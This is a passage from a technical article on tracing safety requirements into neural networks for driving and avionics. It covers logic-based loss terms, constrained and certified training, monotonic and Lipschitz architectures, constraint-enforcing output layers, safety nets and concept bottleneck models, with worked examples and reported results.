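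| Product | *ab* | *a* + *b* − *ab* | 1 − *a* + *ab* | 0.30 |
| Semantic loss | whole rule at once | whole rule at once | whole rule at once | 0.36 |

DL2 needs a comparison, so its entry assumes that R3 means "at least one of the two scores is 0.4 or less". The resulting loss is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Product logic and semantic loss both make R3 0.70 true, and differ only in that semantic loss takes the logarithm. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) points out this similarity and concludes that the two methods probably share many practical problems.

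The wording of a rule can also change the loss. Suppose R3 appears in two documents and the team joins both copies with "and". The rule's truth value under product logic then falls from 0.70 to 0.49, and the DL2 loss doubles. Xu and colleagues prove that semantic loss is the same for all logically equivalent formulas, so it would stay at 0.36. This matters for traceability because, with product logic or DL2, an editorial change to a requirement could alter the trained network.

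The gradients also differ. With Gödel logic, only one part of an "and" or an "or" receives a gradient. In the ten-frame example, R4's margin of 0.08 came entirely from the score in frame 5, so a training step on that margin would adjust only that score. DL2 spreads the gradient more widely, but its loss and gradient drop to zero as soon as the network satisfies the rule.

Flinkow and colleagues compared the methods on three image datasets. One rule concerned similar classes. For example, an image with a fairly high score for "car" should score higher for "truck" than for "dog". On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a network trained without the rules obeyed them 48.7% of the time. DL2 raised this to 52.2%, and a variant of product logic raised it to 90.7%, while accuracy fell from 79.1% to 78.3%. On traffic signs, with a different rule, the methods worked about equally well. DL2 raised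 compliance from 50.0% to 77.3%, and the fuzzy logics raised it to between 74% and 78%. These results are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best combined score from the last ten rounds of training.

When Takemura and Inoue compared logics on adding handwritten digits, product logic gave 91.7% digit accuracy and Gödel logic gave 82.9%. No logic is best in every case, and Flinkow and colleagues suspect that DL2 did badly on CIFAR-10 mostly because of a poor choice of *λ*.

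### Setting a limit instead of a weight

The choice of *λ* is a weak point in the trace, because no safety analysis can produce a number like 0.8 for it. Flinkow and colleagues trained with many values to find good ones. The results didn't rise or fall steadily with *λ*, and short runs didn't reliably predict the results of long ones. *Customizable and Jointly Optimized Route Planning* (2026) warns that a large weight can make training oscillate, while a small one can leave the rule violated.

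Constrained training replaces the weight with a limit. The problem becomes

minimize *L* subject to *V* ≤ *b*

where *L* is the average ordinary loss, *V* is the average R3 loss and *b* is the limit. The training program works with the combined function *L* + *λ*(*V* − *b*), in which *λ* is now called a multiplier, and alternates two updates:

- It moves the network's weights a small step in the direction that lowers *L* + *λV*.
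- It replaces *λ* with max(0, *λ* + *ρ*(*V* − *b*)), where *ρ* is a second step size.

Take *b* = 0.02 and *ρ* = 5, and start with *λ* at 0. With invented values for *V*, the first rounds might look like this:

| Round | *V* | *V* − *b* | New *λ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.70 |

In round 1, R3 has no effect on training. The multiplier then rises while the R3 loss is over the limit and falls once the loss is below it, so training gives more weight to ordinary accuracy again. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties, notes that a fixed penalty is the special case in which *ρ* is zero. In its example, fixed penalties either missed the target or overshot it and reduced accuracy, while the multiplier method hit the target for a wide range of *ρ*. *Neural Slack Variables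 for Shape Constraints* (2026) describes a common refinement that adds a squared penalty for violations to steady the process.

Unlike *λ*, the limit *b* can be derived from a requirement. If the detector reports a label at a score of 0.5 or more, it breaks R3 only when both scores reach 0.5. The product of the scores is then at least 0.25, and the loss is at least −ln 0.75 = 0.288. So if the average loss is 0.02, at most 0.02 / 0.288, or 7%, of the objects can break the rule. To guarantee that at most 1% break it, the team would have to set *b* to about 0.0029.

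That guarantee covers only the average over the training images. The team could give each slice its own limit and multiplier, and add limits on missed pedestrians so that training can't meet R3 by violating R1. A multiplier that keeps rising may mean that no setting of the weights satisfies all the limits at once.

### Certified training

Constrained training measures violations at particular inputs, while certified training optimizes a provable bound on the network's behavior over a whole region, usually all images within small pixel changes of a training image. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) finds that all the best recent methods have interval bound propagation at their core. This technique replaces each input with an interval and computes the resulting interval for each layer's outputs. For a layer that multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix *W*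 and adds *c*, an interval with center *μ* and radius *r* becomes one with center *Wμ* + *c* and radius |*W*|*r*.

For example, a one-layer network with two inputs might compute a raw pedestrian score of 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ and a raw vehicle score of *x*₁ + *x*₂, either of which can exceed 1. For an image with *x*₁ = 0.8 and *x*₂ = 0.3, if each input can change by up to 0.03, the pedestrian score lies between 1.21 and 1.39 and the vehicle score between 1.04 and 1.16. The lowest possible pedestrian score exceeds the highest possible vehicle score, so no such change can switch the classification from pedestrian to vehicle. Certified training adjusts the weights to create this gap.

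With changes of up to 0.05, the intervals are 1.15 to 1.45 and 1.00 to 1.20, which overlap. Yet the pedestrian score would always be higher, by at least 0.05. The method does not show this because it does not account for both scores depending on the same inputs. Bounding the difference between the scores directly, as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes, solves the problem for this network. In deeper networks, the bounds loosen in the same way from layer to layer.

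Many teams use adversarial training, a method that needs less computation, in which the program searches for a harmful change to each image and trains on whatever it finds. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) combined it with seven differentiable logics in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*. They then checked the trained networks by searching again for violations and by using a tool that tries to prove there are none.

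One of their rules is close to R3. A network is given a picture of a die and must report exactly one face from each opposite pair. For networks trained with four fuzzy logics, the search found no violation for 86% to 92% of the images, but the proof tool confirmed the rule for only 3% to 6%, no better than the 6% for a network trained without the rule. On a task with handwritten digits, the fuzzy logics scored 92% to 95% in the search and 0% in the proofs. A new logic by the same researchers, which uses smoothed versions of min and max, reached 15% on the dice and 46% on the digits in the proofs, though the digits result varied widely between training runs.

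The search follows the gradient of the same logic loss the team used in training. Where that loss is flat, the search has no direction, which probably explains much of the difference. A team that tests R3 only with its own R3 loss could therefore get a very misleading result.

### ROAD-R

Most of these experiments use tiny pictures. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) provides a more realistic test, a driving dataset with written logical requirements. It has 22 videos of about eight minutes each. Every box around an object carries some of 41 labels, which describe what the object is, what it is doing and where it is. The researchers wrote 243 rules about these labels, 214 of which forbid two labels from appearing together, as R3 does. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) puts one of these rules in plain language as "A motorbike cannot be a bus".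 The rules allow just under 5 million of the roughly 2.2 trillion possible label combinations.

Giunchiglia and colleagues kept only rules that every human label obeyed. They dropped the rule that an object can't move both toward and away from the car, because some objects were mislabeled as doing both. In a safety project, the team should instead correct the labels and keep the requirement.

Six standard networks, trained without the rules, broke at least one rule in more than 90% of their predictions. All six sometimes labelled a traffic light as both red and green. But missing labels may account for most of the violations, so the 90% figure probably overstates how often the networks contradicted themselves. Two of the rules require every box to have an agent and every agent except a traffic light to have a location. A prediction with no labels breaks exactly these two rules, and the networks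 broke about two rules per prediction on average. The share of faulty predictions also reached 99% at the strictest threshold, where the networks assign the fewest labels.

The researchers then added the rules to the loss, using three fuzzy logics and three weights. With Łukasiewicz logic, four of the six networks gained between 0.9 and 1.4 points on a standard detection score that started at about 30. However, no version significantly reduced the number of predictions that broke a rule, whereas correcting the outputs afterwards removed every violation.

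Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, got a better result with semantic loss. On their version of the ROAD-R task, the share of predictions that obeyed all the rules rose from 65% to 81%. The F1 score, an accuracy measure that reflects both missed and false labels, barely changed, going from 0.27 to 0.28. Their baseline also obeyed the rules far more often than the 2022 networks did, so the two studies aren't directly comparable.

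They also tested rules written by language models. When a small model wrote the ROAD-R rules from a brief description, the share of consistent predictions fell from 65% to 37%. The faulty rules excluded some correct combinations, so the labels and the rules gave the network conflicting training signals. Rules that were merely too loose did little harm.

Other recent results show partial improvement. In *Neuro-Symbolic Hierarchical Intention Anticipation in Human Behavior* (2026), a logic loss cut violations from 5.0% to 2.0%, and an output filter removed the rest. *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* (2025) trains a system to imitate a demonstrated movement while obeying a rule that the demonstration breaks. The imitation and rule losses can't both reach zero, so slight violations can remain.

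### From the loss term to the network's behavior

A loss term is a much better end point for a trace link than a file of weights. In Python, the term for R3 takes one line, and it can carry the same kind of comment as `brake_request`:

```python
# R3
loss = loss - lam * torch.log(1 - p_pedestrian * p_vehicle).mean()
```

A reviewer can confirm that this line matches the requirement exactly. But the line isn't part of the car's software, and the reviewer can't trace it to particular weights, because the R3 term changes nearly all of them, just as the labels do.

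A team can measure the term's effect by training the network with and without it. Giunchiglia et al. and Bortolotti et al. both made this comparison on closely related tasks, and one found no significant drop in violations while the other found a large drop. Because results can differ this much, a team has to make the comparison on its own network, with several training runs, and repeat it whenever it changes *λ* or adds a term for another requirement.

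The loss term also needs suitable data. R2 requires that brake demand not fall as closing speed rises, and DL2 translates this directly into a loss. If the network's brake demand is 60% at 40 kilometers per hour and 57% at 45, with everything else equal, the loss is 3. For a network that works from camera images, the team would need pairs of recordings that differ only in closing speed, which ordinary driving rarely produces. If a small network computes the demand from distance and speed, the program can generate as many pairs as needed. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) supports this kind of training by letting engineers set a separate range for each input, and demonstrates it on a drone controller.

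## Requirements guaranteed by the network's architecture

Engineers can build a small brake network that obeys R2 (brake demand shall not fall as closing speed rises) whatever weights training produces. This guarantee is the closest substitute for a conventional trace link, because R2 traces to one design element and a proof shows that this element is enough to satisfy it. A loss term for R2 would only encourage compliance on the training data.

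### Monotonic networks and the proof of R2

A function is monotonic in an input if its output never falls as that input rises. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) describes the simplest way to build a monotonic network. The network has no negative weights, and its activation function (the fixed function each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs) never falls as that sum rises.

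For R2, only the weights on paths from closing speed need this restriction. Suppose the network takes distance *d* and closing speed *v*. Each unit *i* in the first layer computes

*h*ᵢ = *σ*(*a*ᵢ*v* + *c*ᵢ*d* + *e*ᵢ), with *a*ᵢ ≥ 0

and the output is

brake(*d*, *v*) = Σ *u*ᵢ*h*ᵢ + *k*, with *u*ᵢ ≥ 0

The distance weights *c*ᵢ can have either sign. To prove R2, take any distance *d* and any two speeds *v* ≤ *v*′:

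1. Going from *v* to *v*′ changes the sum inside unit *i* by *a*ᵢ(*v*′ − *v*), which is never negative.
2. The activation function never falls, so no *h*ᵢ falls.
3. The output adds up the *h*ᵢ with non-negative weights, so it doesn't fall either, and brake(*d*, *v*) ≤ brake(*d*, *v*′).

In a deeper network, the last two steps repeat for each layer. To keep the signs right during training, the program can store ordinary numbers and let the network use their absolute values:

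```python
# R2: no negative weight on any path from speed
h = act(speed * w_speed.abs() + distance * w_dist + b1)
brake = h @ w_out.abs() + b2
```

These lines describe the program that runs in the car, unlike the R3 line in the loss function. A reviewer can check them against the proof, and a script can search the frozen weights for a negative number. Here one proof covers every possible weight file. The Vehicle language also links a requirement to a weight file through a proof, but the team has to repeat part of that proof after every retraining.

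The restriction has to cover every path to the output. If someone later adds time to collision (distance divided by closing speed) as a third input, speed also affects the output through that input, which falls as speed rises. The team would then have to make the new input's first-layer weights zero or negative. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) summarizes the general method, in which the engineer chooses the sign of each input's first-layer weights and keeps all later weights non-negative.

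#### Why plain ReLU units are too restrictive

ReLU, a very common activation function, returns max(*x*, 0). Its graph is flat and then climbs, so its slope never decreases. Adding such functions with non-negative weights, or feeding one into another, also gives a function whose slope never decreases. A brake network with ReLU units and non-negative weights can therefore represent only convex functions of closing speed, in which each extra kilometer per hour adds at least as much braking as the one before.

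Suppose the engineers want 30% braking at 20 kilometers per hour, 60% at 40 and 70% at 60. A convex function can't rise by 30 points and then by only 10 over equal intervals, so if the network gets the first two values right, its output at 60 must be at least 90%.

Older designs avoid this with S-shaped activation functions, which level off at both ends. Their gradients almost vanish on the level parts, which makes training slow. Sartor and colleagues instead combine ReLU with its mirror image, min(*x*, 0), which climbs and then stays flat. They prove that four layers with non-negative weights can approximate any monotonic function if the layers alternate between the two. The brake curve above needs only one unit of each kind:

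brake = 0.5 · max(*v*, 0) + 1 · min(*v* − 40, 0) + 40

This gives 30, 60 and 70, and both weights are positive.

Sartor and colleagues also found a way to drop the sign restriction. They split each weight matrix *W* into its positive part *W*⁺ and its negative part *W*⁻, and compute

*y* = *W*⁺*σ*(*x*) + *W*⁻*σ*(−*x*) + *b*

The second term is monotonic too, because *σ*(−*x*) falls as *x* rises and a negative weight reverses that. In tests on five datasets, this design matched or beat the other monotonic methods. Its mean squared error in predicting cars' fuel economy was 7.34, against 10.31 for a basic network with non-negative weights and S-shaped units. It diagnosed heart disease correctly 94% of the time, against 89%. Every method in the comparison enforces monotonicity, though, so these results don't show how much accuracy is lost by guaranteeing it. *Size and depth of monotone neural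 networks* (2022) finds that monotonic networks can also need many more units.

A network that never brakes also satisfies R2. The proof replaces tests of R2, but the team still has to test whether the car brakes hard enough.

### Networks with bounded sensitivity

A monotonic network restricts the direction in which an output can move, while a Lipschitz network restricts how far it can move. A network *F* has the Lipschitz constant *L* if, for all inputs *x* and *x*′,

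‖*F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′)‖ ≤ *L* ‖*x* − *x*′‖

where the bars mean ordinary straight-line distance. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how to build a network with a known *L*. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix has a constant equal to the most that the matrix can stretch any input. ReLU has a constant of 1, and the constants of successive layers multiply to give an upper bound for the network. Engineers usually design each layer so that its constant is at most 1 for any weights, and the whole network's constant is then at most 1 as well.

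This turns the gap between the two highest scores into a guaranteed radius:

*r* = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · *L*)

No input change smaller than *r* can alter the network's answer. The √2 is needed because one score can fall while the other rises.

For the example image from the certified training discussion, the one-layer network's scores (2*x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₁ + *x*₂) are 1.3 and 1.1, so the margin is 0.2. The matrix stretches inputs by a factor of at most 2.30, which gives a guaranteed radius of 0.2 / (1.414 × 2.30) = 0.061. The nearest input that changes the answer is 0.089 away, so the guarantee is correct but the radius is smaller than it could be.

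Brau and colleagues point out that the calculation needs only one run of the network. Complete verification, which either proves that an answer is stable or finds a counterexample, can take impractically long for networks of useful size. But multiplying the layers' constants can give a very loose bound. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each have a product of 1,024, which makes the radius tiny. A known constant also isn't enough on its own, because training must produce large margins too.

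*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps the bound tight with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect an input without stretching it. Its networks have up to 2 billion weights. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their certified accuracy was up to 8% higher than that of earlier Lipschitz networks. Certified accuracy here is the share of images classified correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least 1. On the much easier task of reading handwritten digits, *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reports 97.8% accuracy with a Lipschitz constant of 10.3, and 97.1% for a related method with a constant of 9.8.

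A radius of 1 is small for a camera image. If each of the image's 6.2 million numbers runs from 0 to 1, a change of length 1 spread evenly over the image alters each number by 0.0004, about a tenth of one brightness step. Fog or a different coat changes the image far more.

The radius also guarantees only that the answer is stable. As Brau and colleagues note, a network that is confidently wrong about an image stays wrong for all images within the radius. If the detector misses a crouching child by a wide margin, it is guaranteed to miss the child in every slightly different image too. A Lipschitz bound can therefore support a requirement such as "sensor noise below a stated level shall not change the answer", but not R1.

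### Output layers that correct a prediction

R3, the rule that no object is both pedestrian and vehicle, concerns only the network's outputs. Engineers can therefore add a final layer that moves any forbidden pair of scores into the allowed set. For a single linear limit *a*·*y* ≤ *b* on the outputs *y*, the nearest allowed point is

*P*(*y*) = *y* − *a* · max(0, *a*·*y* − *b*) / ‖*a*‖²

*HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) starts from this formula. If the detector reports a label at a score of 0.5 or more, R3 holds whenever the two scores add up to at most 0.99. This constraint has *a* = (1, 1), ‖*a*‖² = 2 and *b* = 0.99, so the layer subtracts half of any excess over 0.99 from each score.

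| Pedestrian, vehicle | After the layer | Labels reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.30 | pedestrian |
| 0.60, 0.50 | 0.545, 0.445 | pedestrian |
| 0.90, 0.90 | 0.495, 0.495 | neither |

In the last row, the layer enforces R3 by discarding a pedestrian detection that the network had scored at 0.9. A safer layer would replace only the vehicle score, with min(vehicle, 0.99 − pedestrian). This gives the same guarantee and never lowers a pedestrian score. The requirements should specify which layer to use, because R3 as written permits both.

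#### HardNet and DC3

HardNet extends the formula to several limits at once, which can depend on the input. With the limits written as *l* ≤ *Ay* ≤ *u*, the layer computes

*P*(*y*) = *y* + *A*⁺ [max(0, *l* − *Ay*) − max(0, *Ay* − *u*)]

where *A*⁺ = *A*ᵀ(*AA*ᵀ)⁻¹. Min and Azizan prove that the result always obeys the limits, and that the layer doesn't stop the network from approximating any function that obeys them. The proof requires that the limits be compatible and that no row of *A* be a combination of the others, so *A* can't have more rows than the network has outputs. The two-score detector would already break that condition if the team also wanted HardNet to keep each score between 0 and 1, since that makes three rows for two outputs.

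Donti, Rolnick and Kolter had earlier proposed a more general method with a weaker guarantee. Their system, DC3 (Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, 2021, *DC3*), handles equations and inequalities separately. Suppose a network divides a brake demand of 60 between the front and rear axles, and the front may take at most 40. The network outputs only the front share, say 45, and the program completes the answer by computing the rear share as 60 − 45 = 15. It then corrects the front share in small steps,

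front ← front − *γ* · 2 · max(0, front − 40)

and recomputes the rear share each time. With *γ* = 0.1, each step removes a fifth of the excess, so after ten steps the front share is still 40.54. DC3 meets the equation exactly but only approaches the limit, and Donti and colleagues have a proof of convergence only for linear constraints. On a power-grid problem, DC3 ran about ten times as fast as a conventional solver but slightly violated the constraints in 3 of 100 test cases.

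Min and Azizan compared the methods on a simulated robot that has to steer around two obstacles. The cost combines the robot's path and control effort, and a violation means breaking a safety condition stricter than avoiding a collision.

| Method | Cost | Average violation | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 422 | 118.9 | 0.23 ms |
| Penalty in the loss | 480 | 3.95 | 0.22 ms |
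| DC3 | 480 | 3.88 | 15.7 ms |
| HardNet | 519 | 0 | 2.7 ms |
| Conventional safe controller | 948 | 0 | 579 ms |

Compared with the penalty, HardNet's guarantee raised the cost by 8% and the computing time about twelvefold. The constraint improved accuracy in another experiment, where networks learned a curve from 50 points in the middle of its range. HardNet's mean squared error over the whole range was 0.16, against 1.85 for a plain network. The limits gave the network extra information about the curve where there were no training points.

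Curved limits are harder because they have no general formula for the nearest allowed point. Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, replace each curved limit with a straight one near the current output, correct the output, and repeat. They prove that the violation shrinks toward zero under certain conditions, so a team can choose a tolerance but can't get exact compliance in a fixed number of steps. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) covers one kind of curved limit with a layer that keeps every command inside the allowed set using a fixed amount of computation, but doesn't always find the nearest allowed command.

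#### Layers that enforce logical rules

For classifiers with many labels, engineers can write the rules in logic. *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021) adds a layer whose predictions always obey them. *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2022) gives forbidden label combinations a probability of zero. In the semantic loss example, dividing the probabilities of the three allowed combinations by their sum, 0.70, gives 0.43 for "pedestrian only" and 0.29 for each of the others.

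*Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, 2026) measured how such layers affect accuracy. It compared four approaches on artificial tasks with increasingly strict rules. The first was a plain network. The second added CCN+, a rule-enforcing layer that takes part in training. The third passed the plain network's answer to an exact solver, which flips as few labels as possible to satisfy the rules. The fourth predicted the labels one after another, using the earlier ones, and received no rules.

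| Rules per label | Plain network's violations | CCN+ | Exact solver | One label at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.5% | +1.0 | +3.9 | +7.5 |
| 3 | 8.7% | 0.0 | +2.9 | +6.2 |
| 4 | 4.0% | −1.6 | +1.6 | +3.1 |

The last three columns give the change in accuracy in percentage points. The fourth approach was the most accurate, but it broke the rules in up to 1.1% of cases in these rows and offers no guarantee. Exact repair gave a full guarantee and improved accuracy every time. For numerical outputs, a similar built-in layer gave worse predictions than the plain network, and preparing it for the stricter rules took so long that the runs timed out.

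All the correct answers in these tasks obey the rules, so a repair can't make a correct prediction wrong. In a real project, a faulty rule would force the network into errors. Exact repair can also remove the pedestrian label under R3. If the network reports both labels, deleting either one takes a single flip, so the solver may delete either unless the team gives the pedestrian label more weight.

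### Safety nets

A safety net leaves the network's errors in place and stores the right answer for each of them. The combined system computes

output(*x*) = *T*(*x*) if *x* is in the table *T*, and *f*(*x*) otherwise

where *f* is the network. To build the table, a program runs the network on every possible input, compares each output with the known right answer, and saves the ones that differ. A bad network needs a larger table, but the combined system is just as correct. The team has to rebuild the table whenever it retrains the network.

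In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built two safety nets for simplified systems that advise pilots how to avoid other aircraft. One system gives turning advice and consists of 40 networks with 53,792 possible inputs each. The other gives climbing advice and consists of 9 networks with about 4 million possible inputs each.

| | Turning advice | Climbing advice |
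|---|---|---|
| Inputs the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Memory for the corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |
| Time per answer on an ordinary processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GiB or more that a complete table for the real system would need, but the real system has far more possible states than the simplified ones. The safety nets return one of at most nine pieces of advice for each input, so a plain list with one byte per input would take about 2 MiB for turning and 35 MiB for climbing. Both safety nets, as built, are larger than these lists. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would reduce the climbing system to about 20 MiB.

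The guarantee holds only on a grid of inputs. In flight, the system rounds the actual situation to the nearest grid point, and the guarantee does not show that the answer at that point suits the situations between grid points. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier safety net that used verification tools to check whole regions between grid points, but only for a much reduced set of situations.

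A safety net is therefore feasible when a network has a few inputs, someone already has the right answer for every combination of them, and the grid is fine enough that rounding does no harm. A brake network with distance in steps of 0.1 meters and closing speed in steps of 0.5 kilometers per hour has about 120,000 combinations between 10 and 50 meters and up to 150 kilometers per hour, which a program can check in seconds. But a team with 120,000 correct answers could store them directly instead of using a network. The method is worthwhile for larger tables, as long as checking every entry doesn't take too long. The full-scale version of the turning system would have about 1.2 billion states for each network.

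It can't work for the pedestrian detector. An image consists of 6.2 million numbers, each with 256 possible brightness levels, so the number of possible images has about 15 million digits, and nobody has a list of the right answers for them.

### Limits of the guarantees

The four mechanisms can guarantee only relations among the network's inputs and outputs. R2 relates one input to one output, and R3 relates two outputs. R1 refers to the actual presence of a pedestrian on the road, which isn't one of the network's inputs. The only obvious way for an architecture to guarantee R1 is to report a pedestrian in every image. Similarly, an output layer with memory could guarantee R4 by reporting every detected pedestrian forever, but the car would then brake for people who had already left the road.

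Even R2 can be guaranteed this way only if closing speed is an input to the network. A network that maps camera images directly to brake demand has no such input, so the proof doesn't apply. If a separate tracker estimates the speed, the guarantee covers only the estimate. Suppose the car is closing at 60 kilometers per hour but the tracker reports 20. With the earlier brake curve, the network demands 30% braking instead of 70%. The network still satisfies R2, but the car may hit the pedestrian.

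Bounded sensitivity limits the effect of small errors of this kind. The slope of that curve never exceeds 1.5 points per km/h, so a speed error of 2 km/h changes the demand by at most 3 points. However, the brake network cannot compensate for a pedestrian the detector missed.

The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. The R2 proof is unusually robust to rounding because standard rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so each rounded multiplication and addition still preserves the direction of change. This holds if the software always adds the terms in the same order, which some parallel hardware doesn't do, and if its implementation of the activation function never decreases as the input increases.

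The R3 layer is more vulnerable to rounding. In exact arithmetic, the scores of 0.9 and 0.9 became 0.495 and 0.495, and the detector reported neither label. If the software rounds scores to two decimals, both become 0.50, and the detector reports the object as both pedestrian and vehicle. Real systems round much more finely, but any fixed limit can fail this way if its margin is smaller than the rounding error. Lowering the limit from 0.99 to 0.95 would fix this example.

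Approximations during training can cause similar trouble. Hu and colleagues use a shortened formula to update their orthogonal matrices quickly, but its small errors gradually make the matrices less orthogonal. They therefore reset each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data. A team that relies on the resulting radius should also check the constant of the final, rounded weights.

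## Human-readable concepts as a traceable design layer

No useful architecture can guarantee R1, but engineers can design a network to compute human-readable concepts before its answer. A pedestrian usually has a head, a torso and legs. If the network scores these first and computes its answer from the scores alone, each body part can have its own requirement, training data and tests.

### The concept bottleneck

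*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) splits a network into two parts. The function *g* turns an image *x* into a list of concept scores, and *f* turns those scores into the output, so the whole network computes *f*(*g*(*x*)). An engineer can convert an ordinary network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a loss term for each unit. People have to label the concepts in every training image, but not in the images the finished network processes.

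There are three ways to train the two parts:

- Independent: *g* learns to predict the concepts from images, and *f* learns to predict the answer from the human concept labels.
- Sequential: *g* learns first, and *f* then learns from *g*'s scores instead of the labels.
- Joint: both learn at once, by minimizing the loss on the answers plus *λ* times the loss on the concepts.

Koh and colleagues compared them on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing color and beak shape.

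| Network | Wrong species | Wrong concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| No concept training | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The researchers measured the last network's concept error by training linear models afterwards to predict the concepts from its layers. The bottleneck made the bird networks less accurate. On a second task, grading arthritis in knee X-rays from ten medical concepts, the joint and sequential bottlenecks had a slightly lower typical error than the ordinary network (0.418 grades compared with 0.441).

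The useful part for traceability is *f*. In the bird network, it is a single layer with 112 × 200 = 22,400 main weights, each connecting one named attribute to one species. A reviewer can ask whether black wings should count toward "crow" and look up the weight that connects them. The other part, *g*, is a standard image network with more than 20 million weights, which are as hard to trace as they would be without *f*.

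A user can also overwrite a concept score and see how the output changes. Correcting two concepts in the X-ray network cut its typical error from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3. An assessor could use the same procedure as a unit test of *f*.

### Concepts as low-level requirements

For the pedestrian detector, a team might write these requirements for each region of the image:

- LLR-1.1: The `head` score shall be 0.5 or more if and only if the region shows at least half of a person's head.
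- LLR-1.2: The same for `torso`.
- LLR-1.3: The same for `legs`.
- LLR-1.4: The function shall report a pedestrian if at least two of the three scores are 0.5 or more.

LLR-1.4 is an ordinary low-level requirement, and a programmer can implement it directly:

```c
/* LLR-1.4 */
int pedestrian(float head, float torso, float legs) {
    return (head >= 0.5f) + (torso >= 0.5f) + (legs >= 0.5f) >= 2;
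}
```

The other three are smaller versions of R1 and don't meet DO-178C's definition, because nobody can write code for "head" without further information either. Still, each one can have its own labeled images, test set and permitted error rate, and each traces to one unit in the network. If the detector misses a pedestrian, an engineer can look up which scores were too low and collect more images for those concepts.

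The error rates also combine into an estimate for R1. Suppose each unit misses its body part 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, the detector misses a pedestrian only when at least two units fail, which happens 2.8% of the time. When a parked car hides the legs, however, the detector needs both the head and the torso, and it misses 19% of pedestrians. In fog, all three units may fail together. A team would therefore have to measure the error rates separately for each slice and how often the units fail on the same image.

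### A published trace matrix for a pedestrian detector

In *Reevaluating the Safety Impact of Inherent Interpretability on Deep Neural Networks*, Feifel, Bonarens and Köster (2021) carried out a traceability study of this kind on a real pedestrian detector, using prototypes instead of named concepts. A prototype is a list of 256 numbers that training adjusts until it resembles the network's internal description of a typical pedestrian.

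The detector works in four steps:

1. A feature extractor, built on ResNet-50, converts the image into a grid and describes each cell with 256 numbers. The set of possible descriptions is called the latent space.
2. The detector measures the distance *d* from each description to each prototype and converts it to a similarity, log((*d* + 1)/(*d* + 0.0001)). With natural logarithms, this is 9.2 at a distance of 0 and 0.7 at a distance of 1.
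3. It normalizes the similarities, weights them and adds them up to get a confidence score for a pedestrian centered in that cell.
4. A separate layer estimates the pedestrian's height from the same 256 numbers.

Two extra loss terms pull the descriptions of pedestrians toward the prototypes and push those of the background away.

Feifel and colleagues start from a single high-level requirement, that the latent space of the detector shall be interpretable. They derive six low-level requirements from it, which say in substance:

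1. The latent space shall have an explicit structure.
2. The description of a cell shall capture features of a pedestrian's center.
3. Confidence scores shall come from an interpretable calculation.
4. The detector shall learn its acceptance threshold from statistics of the training data.
5. The detector shall combine the prototypes' contributions linearly.
6. The detector shall derive a pedestrian's size from the cell descriptions.

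Their trace matrix links these requirements to four groups of learned parameters and five pieces of source code:

| Item | Kind | Requirements it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | learned | 6 |
| Normalization layer | learned | 1 |
| Weights of the prototypes | learned | 1 |
| Height layer | learned | 1 |
| Network architecture | code | 3 |
| Distance measure | code | 3 |
| Matching of cells to labeled pedestrians | code | 1 |
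| Loss function | code | 2 |
| Removal of duplicate detections | code | 2 |

This is much more specific than a link from R1 to a weight file. For example, the normalization layer is there to set the acceptance threshold, so an engineer who doubts the threshold knows to check that layer. The prototypes, however, serve all six requirements, so their row of the matrix doesn't single out any one of them.

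The larger problem is that the matrix has no row for the feature extractor. The matrix traces roughly 1,300 parameters, 1,024 of which belong to the four prototypes. ResNet-50 has more than 20 million weights, so the matrix covers fewer than one in 10,000. Feifel and colleagues openly exclude the extractor, because learned features are the reason for using a network. But their second requirement is about the extractor's output, so the matrix omits the component most responsible for meeting it.

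The chain also starts, oddly, with an interpretable latent space. This is a property of the design, and a detector could have it and still miss half the pedestrians. A safety team would still need to link R1 to these six requirements, which the study doesn't do.

#### Miss rates and evidence

The prototypes did not make the detector less accurate. The study reports a log-average miss rate, which averages the share of missed pedestrians over a range of false-alarm rates:

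| Detector | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Four prototypes | 13.78% |
| One prototype | 14.72% |
| Simplified baseline, no prototypes | 14.90% |
| Full baseline, no prototypes | 11.00% |

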